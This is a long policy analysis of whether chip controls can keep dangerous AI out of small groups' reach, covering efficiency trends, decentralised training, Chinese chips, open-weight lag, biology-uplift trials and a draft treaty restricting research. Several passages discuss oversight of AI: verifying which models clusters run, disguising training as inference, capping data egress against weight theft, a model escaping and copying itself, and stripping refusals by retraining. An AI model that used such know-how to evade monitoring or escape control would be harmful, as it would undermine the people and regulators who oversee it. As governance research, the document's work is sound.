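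Several assumptions make these waits look too short. The formula counts only one successful training run, though developers usually use a lot of compute on experiments and failed runs first. It also assumes that the group learns each new method as soon as anyone invents it, but the leading companies keep many of their methods secret. Memory is a particular problem for the single card. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about 1 terabyte, and an RTX 4090 holds 24 gigabytes, so storing one copy would take more than forty cards. The last column is realistic only if much smaller models can acquire the same dangerous ability.

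A group that started training as soon as its chips could train the model in a year would still have to wait that year for the model. It could finish slightly sooner by waiting for better methods and then training for a shorter time. If the computation needed falls 10-fold each year, the quickest plan for the sixteen H100s is a run of about five months, ending 3.4 years from now.

These waits are uncomfortably short compared with the time needed to build locks into chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to reach enough chips, a total of 5.5 to 8 years. If training efficiency triples each year, even the earliest of those dates is about when sixteen older H100s could train the 10^26 FLOP model. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, the locks would come years too late for that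 model, though they could still restrain much larger ones.

### Why estimates of the yearly gain differ

Researchers mostly estimate g from past models. They collect models with estimates of their training compute, choose a score on a set of standard tests, and measure how much less compute later models needed to reach it. The data are sparse because companies seldom publish their training compute and models soon get top marks on the older tests. Some trend lines are based on only two or three models.

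| Estimate | Fall per year, with range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times (2 to 50) | Mostly pre-training |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 times (2 to 50) | All training |
| Aaron Scher, 2025 | 20 times (2 to 200) | Catching up with an earlier model |

The estimates cover different parts of model development. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge mass of text. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems step by step. The best-known estimate, 3 times a year, leaves post-training out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure of 2 to 6 times, taken from a 2024 study. By contrast, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which gathers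 most of these estimates, reports that early models trained to reason brought roughly a tenfold saving on some science and mathematics tests. Its best guess of 10 times a year is meant to include everything.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls also depend on the method. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a 6-fold fall per year with their main statistical model, 20-fold with another, and about 10-fold by directly comparing models that matched earlier ones with less compute.

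The highest figures come from Aaron Scher of MIRI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher 2025) estimates how fast other developers can match a capability after somebody has reached it, which is separate from how much further the leaders get with a given amount of compute. Followers can move faster because they know the capability is possible, often know roughly how it was achieved, and can learn from the leader's model. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher found that the compute needed to reach a given capability level fell by a median factor of 16 per year. A weighted average across levels was near 60.

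Rohin Shah, one of the *Rosetta Stone* researchers, objected that the results at different capability levels ranged from about 2 times a year to nearly 30,000, which suggested an unreliable method. He also said Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 had inflated the average, since many people think their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher excluded those models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that part of his criticism. He still thought the method exaggerated, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. But his own forecast for the following year implied a fall of nearly 13 times, and Scher's was 20, so they disagreed less than their argument suggested.

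Researchers also disagree about what the gains consist of. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that changes in model design explain so large a gain, and thinks much of it came from better training data. That would fit the much lower estimate in Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which puts progress at about 1.6 times a year for a fixed dataset and model size.

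Some improvements may also help people more if they already have a lot of compute. Earlier work estimated that pre-training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested important innovations from that period in small training runs and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Including other innovations brought the total to less than a hundredfold. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM in training runs of increasing size. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating this trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of over 20,000 times.

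Gundlach and colleagues stopped their experiments at 10^18 FLOP, so their result doesn't show that small groups gain less from each new method, which would make chip controls more effective. Sixteen H100s running for a year perform about 250,000 times as much computation, close to the scale at which the extrapolated gain is enormous. The result does suggest that a technique useful only in runs of 10^26 FLOP will not help a group limited to 10^23 FLOP. Nobody has measured how much recent progress comes from such techniques.

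Scher's catching-up rate is the right measure for predicting when a small group could train a dangerous model. Such a group would benefit from better data as much as from better algorithms, so 1.6 times a year is too low unless it cannot get the data. Three times is probably also too low, because it leaves out post-training. The figure of sixty times depends on one way of averaging, and Scher does not forecast that rate. Ten times a year seems a reasonable middle figure, though tests may overstate what cheaper models can do in practice.

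All these rates describe a period in which people did most of the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and each generation sped up the next. Limits on hardware might then do little to stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. Epoch AI's Anson Ho leans against this, because researchers often learn whether an idea works only by testing it in a large run, but he gives a 15 per cent chance to a 100,000-fold gain in one year. At that rate the sixteen H100s would need about six months. But at first only whoever ran the automated researchers would have the gain, and a small group would have to wait until someone leaked or published the methods.

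### Learning from a stronger model, and thinking for longer

Distillation means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, was a compressed version of Google's BERT language model that kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance and took about 3 per cent of the compute to train. Estimates of g often count only the compute spent on the smaller model, so distillation shows up as a sudden improvement in efficiency. The smaller model's developer does save compute, but the world as a whole does not, because somebody had to train the larger model first.

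Distillation therefore shortens the wait between the first dangerous model and the second, but it doesn't make the first arrive sooner. If an effective treaty stopped everyone from training models above some level, nobody could distill a stronger model, and g would probably fall. Without such a treaty, each advance by a leading company also helps everyone who can collect its model's answers.

Reasoning at inference time also weakens training thresholds. A model that reasons at length before answering can solve problems it would get wrong if it answered quickly, and Epoch AI found that on some tests this improvement was as large as the one from the Transformer. Training thresholds do not count the compute used for this reasoning. Shah raised this with Scher, noting that training compute used to be a good measure of what it took to achieve a capability but no longer is.

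How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who needs a single answer, such as a plan for one attack, might let a modest machine run for weeks. Someone who needs thousands of copies running at once still needs a data centre, and Barnett points out that a regulator would already be monitoring it. Machines are also improving at running AI agents by more than their raw speed suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, while computing power grew 2.6 times.

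### Cheaper chips

Better methods reduce C0, and cheaper chips increase C1. According to Epoch AI, the B300, a recent successor to the 2022 H100, costs about the same US$40,000 and performs 13.5 × 10^15 four-bit operations per second. That makes it about 3.4 times as powerful as an H100 by TPP, the performance measure in American export rules, though its advantage is smaller at the higher precision that most training uses. If the improvement took three years, the computing power that the same money could buy grew by a factor of about 1.5 each year.

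For a group with a fixed budget, cheaper hardware multiplies g. If methods improve threefold a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, g rises from 3 to 4.5, and the wait for the 10^26 FLOP capability drops from 5.5 years to 4. If methods improve tenfold a year, the same hardware gains shorten the wait from 2.6 years to 2.2. A limit in H100-equivalents, such as MIRI's, cancels this effect because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance, but a limit on the number of chips would not. Even MIRI's limit gets harder to enforce as the permitted computing power fits into fewer chips and more organisations can afford to exceed it.

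### Training at many sites

Chip controls are easiest to enforce when the chips are all in one building. The largest training runs now draw well over 100 megawatts, and some projections reach 5 gigawatts by 2030, more than most sites can supply. Companies have therefore begun to spread training over several data centres. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls training distributed when one organisation coordinates all the sites, and decentralised when nobody does, such as when volunteers pool their machines over the internet. New methods make both easier by reducing the data passed between sites, often by a factor of up to 500.

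Distributed training by a large company changes little for a regulator. The company still has an address, a payroll and a power contract, and inspectors can count its sites together. A rule that looks at one data centre or one cloud provider at a time would miss part of a distributed training run, so registers would have to record which sites work together, and providers would have to share information. The American remote-access rule already counts linked data centres together.

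Decentralised training would be much harder to govern. Kryś and colleagues are most concerned that such a system would be hard to shut down. Governments might need to stop a model that someone was misusing or that had escaped control, but a network with no operator would leave them nobody to order, and other machines could replace any that dropped out. A limit on the size of unmonitored clusters would also be much less effective, since it is meant to keep each one too small to matter. If a hundred clusters of sixteen H100s could work together without loss, the gap in the example would shrink from 400 times to 4 times. At 10 times a year, it would close in about seven months.

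Nobody can currently train a model on machines in different places without losing some performance. By mid-2025, start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, using machines on different continents, but these models did worse on tests than others of their size. By 2026 Barnett could cite a model trained this way with 72 billion, which is still much smaller than the trillion-parameter models that leading developers train. Volunteers have pooled a lot of hardware before. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, but the parts of a protein simulation need to communicate much less than the parts of a training run.

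Spreading the work across volunteers' computers does not reduce the total compute needed either. Kryś and colleagues expect the big cloud companies to stay ahead, since they can adopt any method that helps the volunteers and will have far more chips. They still consider export controls on chips worthwhile for the foreseeable future.

Some developers welcome decentralised training because it could let people train advanced AI without large clusters, which is also why it worries regulators. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) complain that whoever controls the largest clusters controls the most advanced AI. Their company, Spheroid Labs, wants people with ordinary graphics cards to train large models together, each working on one block of the model. So far it has demonstrated this only on a small text dataset and a few rented machines. By mid-2025,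 investors had put about US$145 million into start-ups with similar aims.

Kryś and colleagues think that models many people own together could keep a few companies or governments from gaining control over everyone else. They also think hospitals and other owners of private data could help train a model without handing their records to anyone.

Supporters of decentralised training have a good answer to people who fear the licensing powers that the strictest chip controls would create. If no one can turn a model off, no government can do so to silence its critics. But dangerous models would be protected too. A member of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual probably couldn't persuade thousands of volunteers to train a weapon, but wouldn't have to, because a community that trains a model together will probably let everyone download it. Decentralised training seems a reasonable safeguard while its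 models lag well behind the frontier and could not help anyone cause mass death. Its supporters have not explained what they would do once that is no longer true.

### Chips from outside the present suppliers

China is the only country close to making advanced AI chips in quantity without the companies that now dominate the supply. Epoch AI estimates that China's leading designer, Huawei, made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Because these chips are slower than Nvidia's, the 2026 total amounts to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

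The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips would use Chinese-made stacks. That figure may be too high, since *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making such memory in volume. Huawei ships its own high-bandwidth memory but does not name the manufacturer.

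If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output would be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. On optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Huawei has since sped up part of its plan. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the Ascend 960DT chip should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

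Chip output as a share of Nvidia's is the right figure for judging who is ahead, but it is a poor guide to whether China could train a particular model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia already holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and will hold 141,000 in early 2028. That is only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But 81,000 H100-equivalents running at half their peak speed would perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

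Real performance would be lower, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei's engineers could not get a run to finish, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. But Chinese developers are learning. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the delivery company Meituan reports training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. American export controls may be speeding this up, because developers who cannot buy enough Nvidia chips have to work with Huawei's and find their faults.

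Chinese chip production most weakens controls that the United States runs alone. Washington can require a location check on an Nvidia chip but not on one that Huawei sells in Shanghai. Chinese production matters much less for an agreement between the two governments, because China's chips come from a few large factories and Beijing could count them about as easily as Washington can count Nvidia's. Barnett thinks tracking new chips will remain considerably easier than finding those already sold, and notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. So the spread of production makes Beijing's consent essential but does not put chipmaking within reach of small groups.

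### The moving frontier

The improvements that help small groups also help large ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, leading models in 2030 would take about 3,000 times as much compute as today's. In the earlier example, a developer with a 10^26 FLOP run has 400 times the compute of the sixteen H100s. At the slow rate, the small group would need 5.5 years to match that developer's model. By then the model's capability would have long been ordinary, and if the developer's runs had grown fivefold a year, it would have 2.5 million times the group's compute.

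Some people conclude that governing the most powerful models is enough. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that malicious people could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power under an international system of chip controls. They think the system could probably govern the most powerful models anyway, and that these are likely to be the main threat to international security, so they would probably exempt consumer graphics cards. This position is attractive because it leaves home computers alone and regulators would only have to watch the biggest clusters, which will always be few.

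Whether it works depends on whether a stronger model in responsible hands makes a weaker one harmless. The T in the formula, the time between the first developer reaching a capability and a small group doing so, is also the defenders' head start. This can be very useful in computer security. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, the companies that maintain the software can use it to find and repair them, which protects everyone who installs the repairs. A small group that trains an equivalent model three years later will find most of the flaws gone. But defenders have to use the time, and organisations with old equipment often do not. The head start also has to be long enough, and at 60 times a year it would be only about 18 months.

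The same reasoning fails when a fixed level of capability is enough to cause a catastrophe. A 1945 fission bomb would still destroy a city today, although the nuclear powers have had far better weapons for decades. If a model could guide an unskilled person through making and releasing a pathogen that kills billions, a more capable model elsewhere would not make the pathogen less deadly. The more capable model might help design a vaccine, but the vaccine would still have to reach nearly everyone. Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerabilities are of this kind.

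Epoch AI warns that soon after leading models can help novices make biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves. On the figures above, "soon" means about two to nine years for a person with one graphics card, provided the memory problem can be solved. Governments could use this temporary head start to stock masks, install better ventilation and prepare vaccine factories.

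A government that wanted to keep a fixed capability out of reach would have to keep lowering its limit on training compute as training became more efficient. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, which is 190 times what one RTX 4090 can do in a year. If the compute needed for the forbidden capability fell tenfold each year, the limit would have to drop to one card's yearly output in about 2.3 years. If it fell threefold each year, this would take just under five years. This is why the treaty also restricts research into more efficient training.

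## What can chip controls do once a dangerous model exists?

Limits on training do nothing about a model that somebody has already trained, and running it takes far less hardware than making it did.

### Building and running

Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection AI, describes an open-weight model with about 500 billion weights. One stage of Beam's training, in which the model practised tasks and learned from its successes, used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks. At about four bits per weight, a copy of Beam takes up less than 300 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two of those chips.

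Some open models are much bigger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At four bits each, the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 19 H100s. That is just over the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would let people own without supervision. But the treaty's limit is based on computing speed, and the main difficulty in running a big model is having enough memory. Someone could run the model from the ordinary memory of a large server with no AI chips, at perhaps a few words a second.

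Barnett mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters to defend against training spread over many sites. The same cap would keep the largest models off those clusters but not off ordinary servers, and small models keep improving. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

A government that wants to control training can concentrate on a few dozen companies, but to control every use of a finished model, it would have to supervise anyone with a handful of good chips, and eventually anyone with a good computer.

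### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

After South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons around 1990, inspectors could compare the uranium its enrichment plant had produced with the uranium the country still had. Inspectors could not account for model weights this way, because copying them leaves the original intact. Barnett puts the size of the top open models at one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a gigabit connection.

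Ordinary training also produces many copies of a model's weights. The weights sit on many chips at once, and developers save them repeatedly so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Reflection AI saved the full state of Beam every 250 steps during pre-training (7.7 terabytes per save) and every two steps during the later practice stage (14.5 terabytes per save). Even a tamper-proof log of these saves would not prove that every copy had been deleted. Barnett points out that someone with access to the hardware might extract the weights by measuring its physical behaviour, and that the developer could do this more easily than any outsider. He considers verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

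This matters most between rivals. If Washington told Beijing it had destroyed a dangerous model, Beijing could not confirm it. Barnett concludes that creating such a model should at least trigger monitoring of everything the developer runs and continued surveillance for theft. He admits that the model may have been stolen before the surveillance began. In this case chip control does lead back to watching people, though at first only the developer's staff.

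### How soon anyone can download a strong model

Anyone can download weights that a developer publishes, without having to steal them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each major open model's score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open model.

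Other groups used other tests. Epoch AI has estimates for general ability and cybersecurity, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared tests with public questions to tests with secret questions.

| Measurement | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model, December 2026 | 3 months |
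| Raschka, best American open model, December 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Same post, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private test results suggests that some open developers tune their models to well-known questions, so Raschka's three-month figure is probably too short for many practical tasks. He also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The longer cybersecurity figures seem a better guide for dangerous abilities, though that gap has been shrinking from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured earlier.

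Even ten months is short compared with the years a small group with sixteen H100s would need to train such a model itself. If one company publishes its model, everyone avoids most of that delay.

### Can AI already help a lone attacker?

Whether the short lag is dangerous depends on how much the models can help someone with bad intentions and little skill. By early 2025, an OpenAI model had outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. But a good answer does not guarantee that an experiment will work.

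The largest test of the difference is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, had access to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. A random half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the misuse filters switched off. The others had the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group any techniques. The tasks included growing human cells, assembling DNA and making a harmless virus, and together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

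Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), but the difference could be due to chance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any of the models.

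So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The tasks were also easier than a real attack in that participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together. The models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

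*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, makes the result less reassuring. It re-examines what participants with AI did in the DNA task. In the original count, 56 people requested the correct materials and only 12 succeeded, so poor lab technique seemed to be the obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. The people who chose correctly may also have been the most capable, so better advice would probably not have brought everyone up to that rate. But the models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

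Computer-based work shows much larger gains. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Anthropic's trials of its 2025 models, on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, found smaller gains. Scores were 2.53 times higher with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times higher with Claude Sonnet 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Zhang and colleagues report that this evidence contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Neither set of trials involved laboratory work.

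Researchers disagree about how much the need for laboratory skill still protects people. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic techniques. People with some university biology may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that they may gain more from AI because they ask better questions and can recognise a bad answer.

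Evidence from mid-2025 models indicates that AI probably did not enable an untrained person to cause mass death. Nobody seems to have repeated the laboratory trial of novices with late-2026 models, but anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same general score as the best public model of September 2026. That public model is a year newer than almost anything the novices used.

Developers of open models do assess this risk, but relative to other models. Reflection AI rates Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, meaning it does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders compared with similar open-weight models. That standard is reasonable for one release, since withholding Beam would not remove the others. It is weak as a general rule because, if each developer compares its model only with those already available, many small increases in risk can add up to a total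 that nobody would have approved all at once.

### One good answer or many copies

Chips still determine how much work a model can do, even when anyone can have the weights. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Beam uses about 23 billion of its weights for each token, and each weight takes roughly two operations, so a token takes about 47 billion operations (FLOP). If an H100 runs at a tenth of its top speed of 10^15 operations per second, it produces about 2,000 tokens a second. That is enough for about 40 copies writing 50 tokens a second each, which is faster than anyone can read. Sixteen H100s could run nearly 700 copies, and 100,000 could run more than four million.

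Automated AI research is the clearest case where this matters. Barnett worries about models that could advance AI methods just by being run, without any large training run. Seven hundred tireless AI researchers in an unregistered cluster would be serious, but a company with 100,000 chips would have 6,000 times as many, plus the hardware to test their ideas. A register of the large clusters would therefore cover nearly all of this work. Hardware would also limit a model that escaped and copied itself between machines. It might survive on scattered hardware, where it could be extremely hard to shut down, but its total output would stay small unless it got into the big data centres.

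Some harms that sound large need little hardware. Writing a personal message of 1,000 tokens to each of 100 million people takes 10^11 tokens, which sixteen H100s would finish in about five weeks. Chip controls would therefore do little against text propaganda. Cyberattacks vary in how much hardware they need, since finding one flaw may take a few copies of the model while attacking thousands of organisations at once takes many.

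A lone attacker who needs advice needs almost no computing power. Participants in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, a single copy of the model running at 50 tokens a second would produce a day's answers in about a quarter of an hour. Even if a government could slow every chip in the world tenfold, the attacker would wait only two and a half hours. Limits on the speed or number of copies therefore cannot prevent this kind of harm, which is the kind Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance is about.

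### Checking what large clusters run

Barnett describes two ways inspectors could monitor the use of large clusters. They could look for prohibited work, such as weapons design, or confirm that the chips run only approved models. To allow the second check, the operator could record requests and answers, and inspectors could rerun a random sample on their own machine with the approved weights. If 1 per cent of the answers came from another model, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

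That check would expose real people's requests to inspectors, or at least to software the inspectors control, so it intrudes on the public in a way that counting chips does not. It also cannot catch someone who uses an approved model for a bad purpose. Catching that person depends on monitoring by the company that provides the model.

Training is hard to distinguish from use. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would start with this distinction, because their treaty would restrict new training but let existing models keep running. But in the practice stage of Beam's training, about 80 per cent of the hardware ran the model to produce attempts at tasks, while the rest updated the weights. An inspector who saw only that 80 per cent could easily mistake it for a service with many customers. Inspectors would need access to the whole cluster and the traffic within it.

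### Keeping the weights from getting out

Barnett thinks it would be far easier never to train a catastrophically dangerous model than to contain one. If somebody trains one anyway, the remaining chance is to keep its weights inside the developer's data centre. The weights take up much more space than the model's answers, so the operator can cap outgoing data and still serve users. A billion words a day is only about 6 gigabytes of text. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 100 days to remove one terabyte, although compressing the weights would shorten this.

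Preventing deliberate release is a matter of law. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and set the release of the weights for 4 November, so a regulator would have had twelve days to object. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cybersecurity risks of some leading closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the framework reportedly does not yet cover open models. This seems backwards, since a company can restrict or withdraw a closed model after a mistake but cannot recall published weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also doesn't help much after release. Beam refuses or deflects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests in Reflection AI's tests, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply.

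Reflection AI argues that openness lets outside researchers find flaws in models, and spreads the benefits of AI beyond a few companies. Both points are strong for models that could not help anyone cause mass death. A review before publication would preserve most of those benefits if the reviewers refused only models with specific dangerous abilities and explained why.

Chip controls still help by limiting how many developers have a dangerous model to release. If ten developers reach a capability and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of publishing or losing the weights, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for three developers. An American rule alone would not achieve this, because the strongest open model is Chinese.

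## Does preserving the chip bottleneck require policing researchers and home computers?

Better methods let developers get the same capability from fewer chips, so a limit on compute keeps a dangerous capability out of reach only while methods don't improve. Methods will keep improving unless governments restrict the research behind them. Some of that research needs only a good idea and an ordinary computer, so a government that wants to stop it has to find out what particular people are working on. If each of these steps holds, lasting chip controls end up requiring the surveillance they were meant to replace. Bostrom's imaginary ban on nuclear physics failed in much the same way, because physicists kept thinking about the subject after it was banned.

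### A treaty that restricts research

MIRI's draft treaty illustrates this problem, since Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, accept that chip limits cannot last on their own. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Some open models had already used more than that by 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.

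Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find and register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about US$500,000 worth of chips in 2025), and either move it to a declared site or declare its current site. The cluster limit matches the training limits. Sixteen H100s running low-precision arithmetic at half their top speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which Scher and colleagues consider impractically slow.

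The restricted research covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. An international technical body would decide which projects could continue under monitoring and which had to stop. Governments would have to prevent people from funding, supervising, teaching or publishing the banned work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

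Each government would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track where they work now, and place auditors inside selected organisations. Governments would offer asylum to employees who exposed a secret project and to their families, and would void non-disclosure agreements that barred such disclosures. Intelligence agencies would keep looking for violations using their own methods. A footnote suggests that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

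Unlike a chip register, these measures make a person's field of study a reason for two governments to question them, though they don't require anyone to wear a camera.

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and to open a channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 19 November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). They have announced no limits on AI training or research, and they are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

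### How fast the limits would shrink

The case for restricting research is that if the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, the size of cluster that governments have to monitor must fall threefold too. That size would fall from sixteen H100s to a single RTX 4090 gaming card in about three and a half years, or in about twenty months if the compute needed fell tenfold each year. The training limit would take longer to fall to one card's yearly output, because the cluster limit allows for an owner who trains for two years. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and write that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable".

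The treaty would probably slow this trend even without a research ban, because researchers could no longer test ideas in very large runs or distill ever stronger models. At 1.6-fold a year, the lowest published estimate, work that needs a cluster at the treaty's limit would fit on one card after about eight years. But companies that could not improve their models by buying more chips would have strong reason to work on efficiency, so progress would be unlikely to stop.

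The compute AI needs might also fall in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut it by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size would reduce the largest safe cluster from sixteen H100s to about two, and governments would have to find all the clusters in between at short notice. That would be hard, because according to the draft's commentary, searches would probably become quite difficult below 100 chips. If an approach to AI needed very little compute, no limit on cluster size would work.

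Erosion of the chip bottleneck is much easier to manage among large developers. Inspectors already monitor them, so lowering the limit on their training runs is an administrative change. The pressure to watch more people comes from the small clusters and single machines that the treaty leaves unmonitored.

### Restricting research without watching researchers

Inspecting data centres would not catch all AI research, because some of it doesn't need large clusters. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, which together had roughly the computing power of one RTX 4090. Most of the team worked at Google, and much later progress seems to have needed far bigger tests, so a cap on training would hold up some research by itself, though it would not have held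 up the Transformer.

Governments could still intervene at several points before reaching anyone's private work. Under the draft, inspectors would check that approved training runs used only approved methods, so someone who found a better one could not use it in a legal data centre. Scher and colleagues think domestic efforts could start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed. This seems right, since few people would spend years on work they could neither publish nor sell. These measures apply to data centres, journals, universities and companies, but they miss people who work alone and governments that cheat. To find those, the draft relies on interviews, informants and spies.

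If progress comes from many people each adding small improvements, a ban still works fairly well when a few people evade it. Suppose 95 per cent of researchers stopped and progress slowed in proportion. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency would fall to about 6 per cent, and the cluster limit would take some 70 years to shrink to one gaming card. Progress would probably slow less, because researchers often duplicate one another's work. If it varied with the square root of the number of researchers, the limit would reach one gaming card in about 16 years. Either way, governments could miss one researcher in twenty and still gain a lot of time, whereas Bostrom's panopticon might fail if it missed one plotter.

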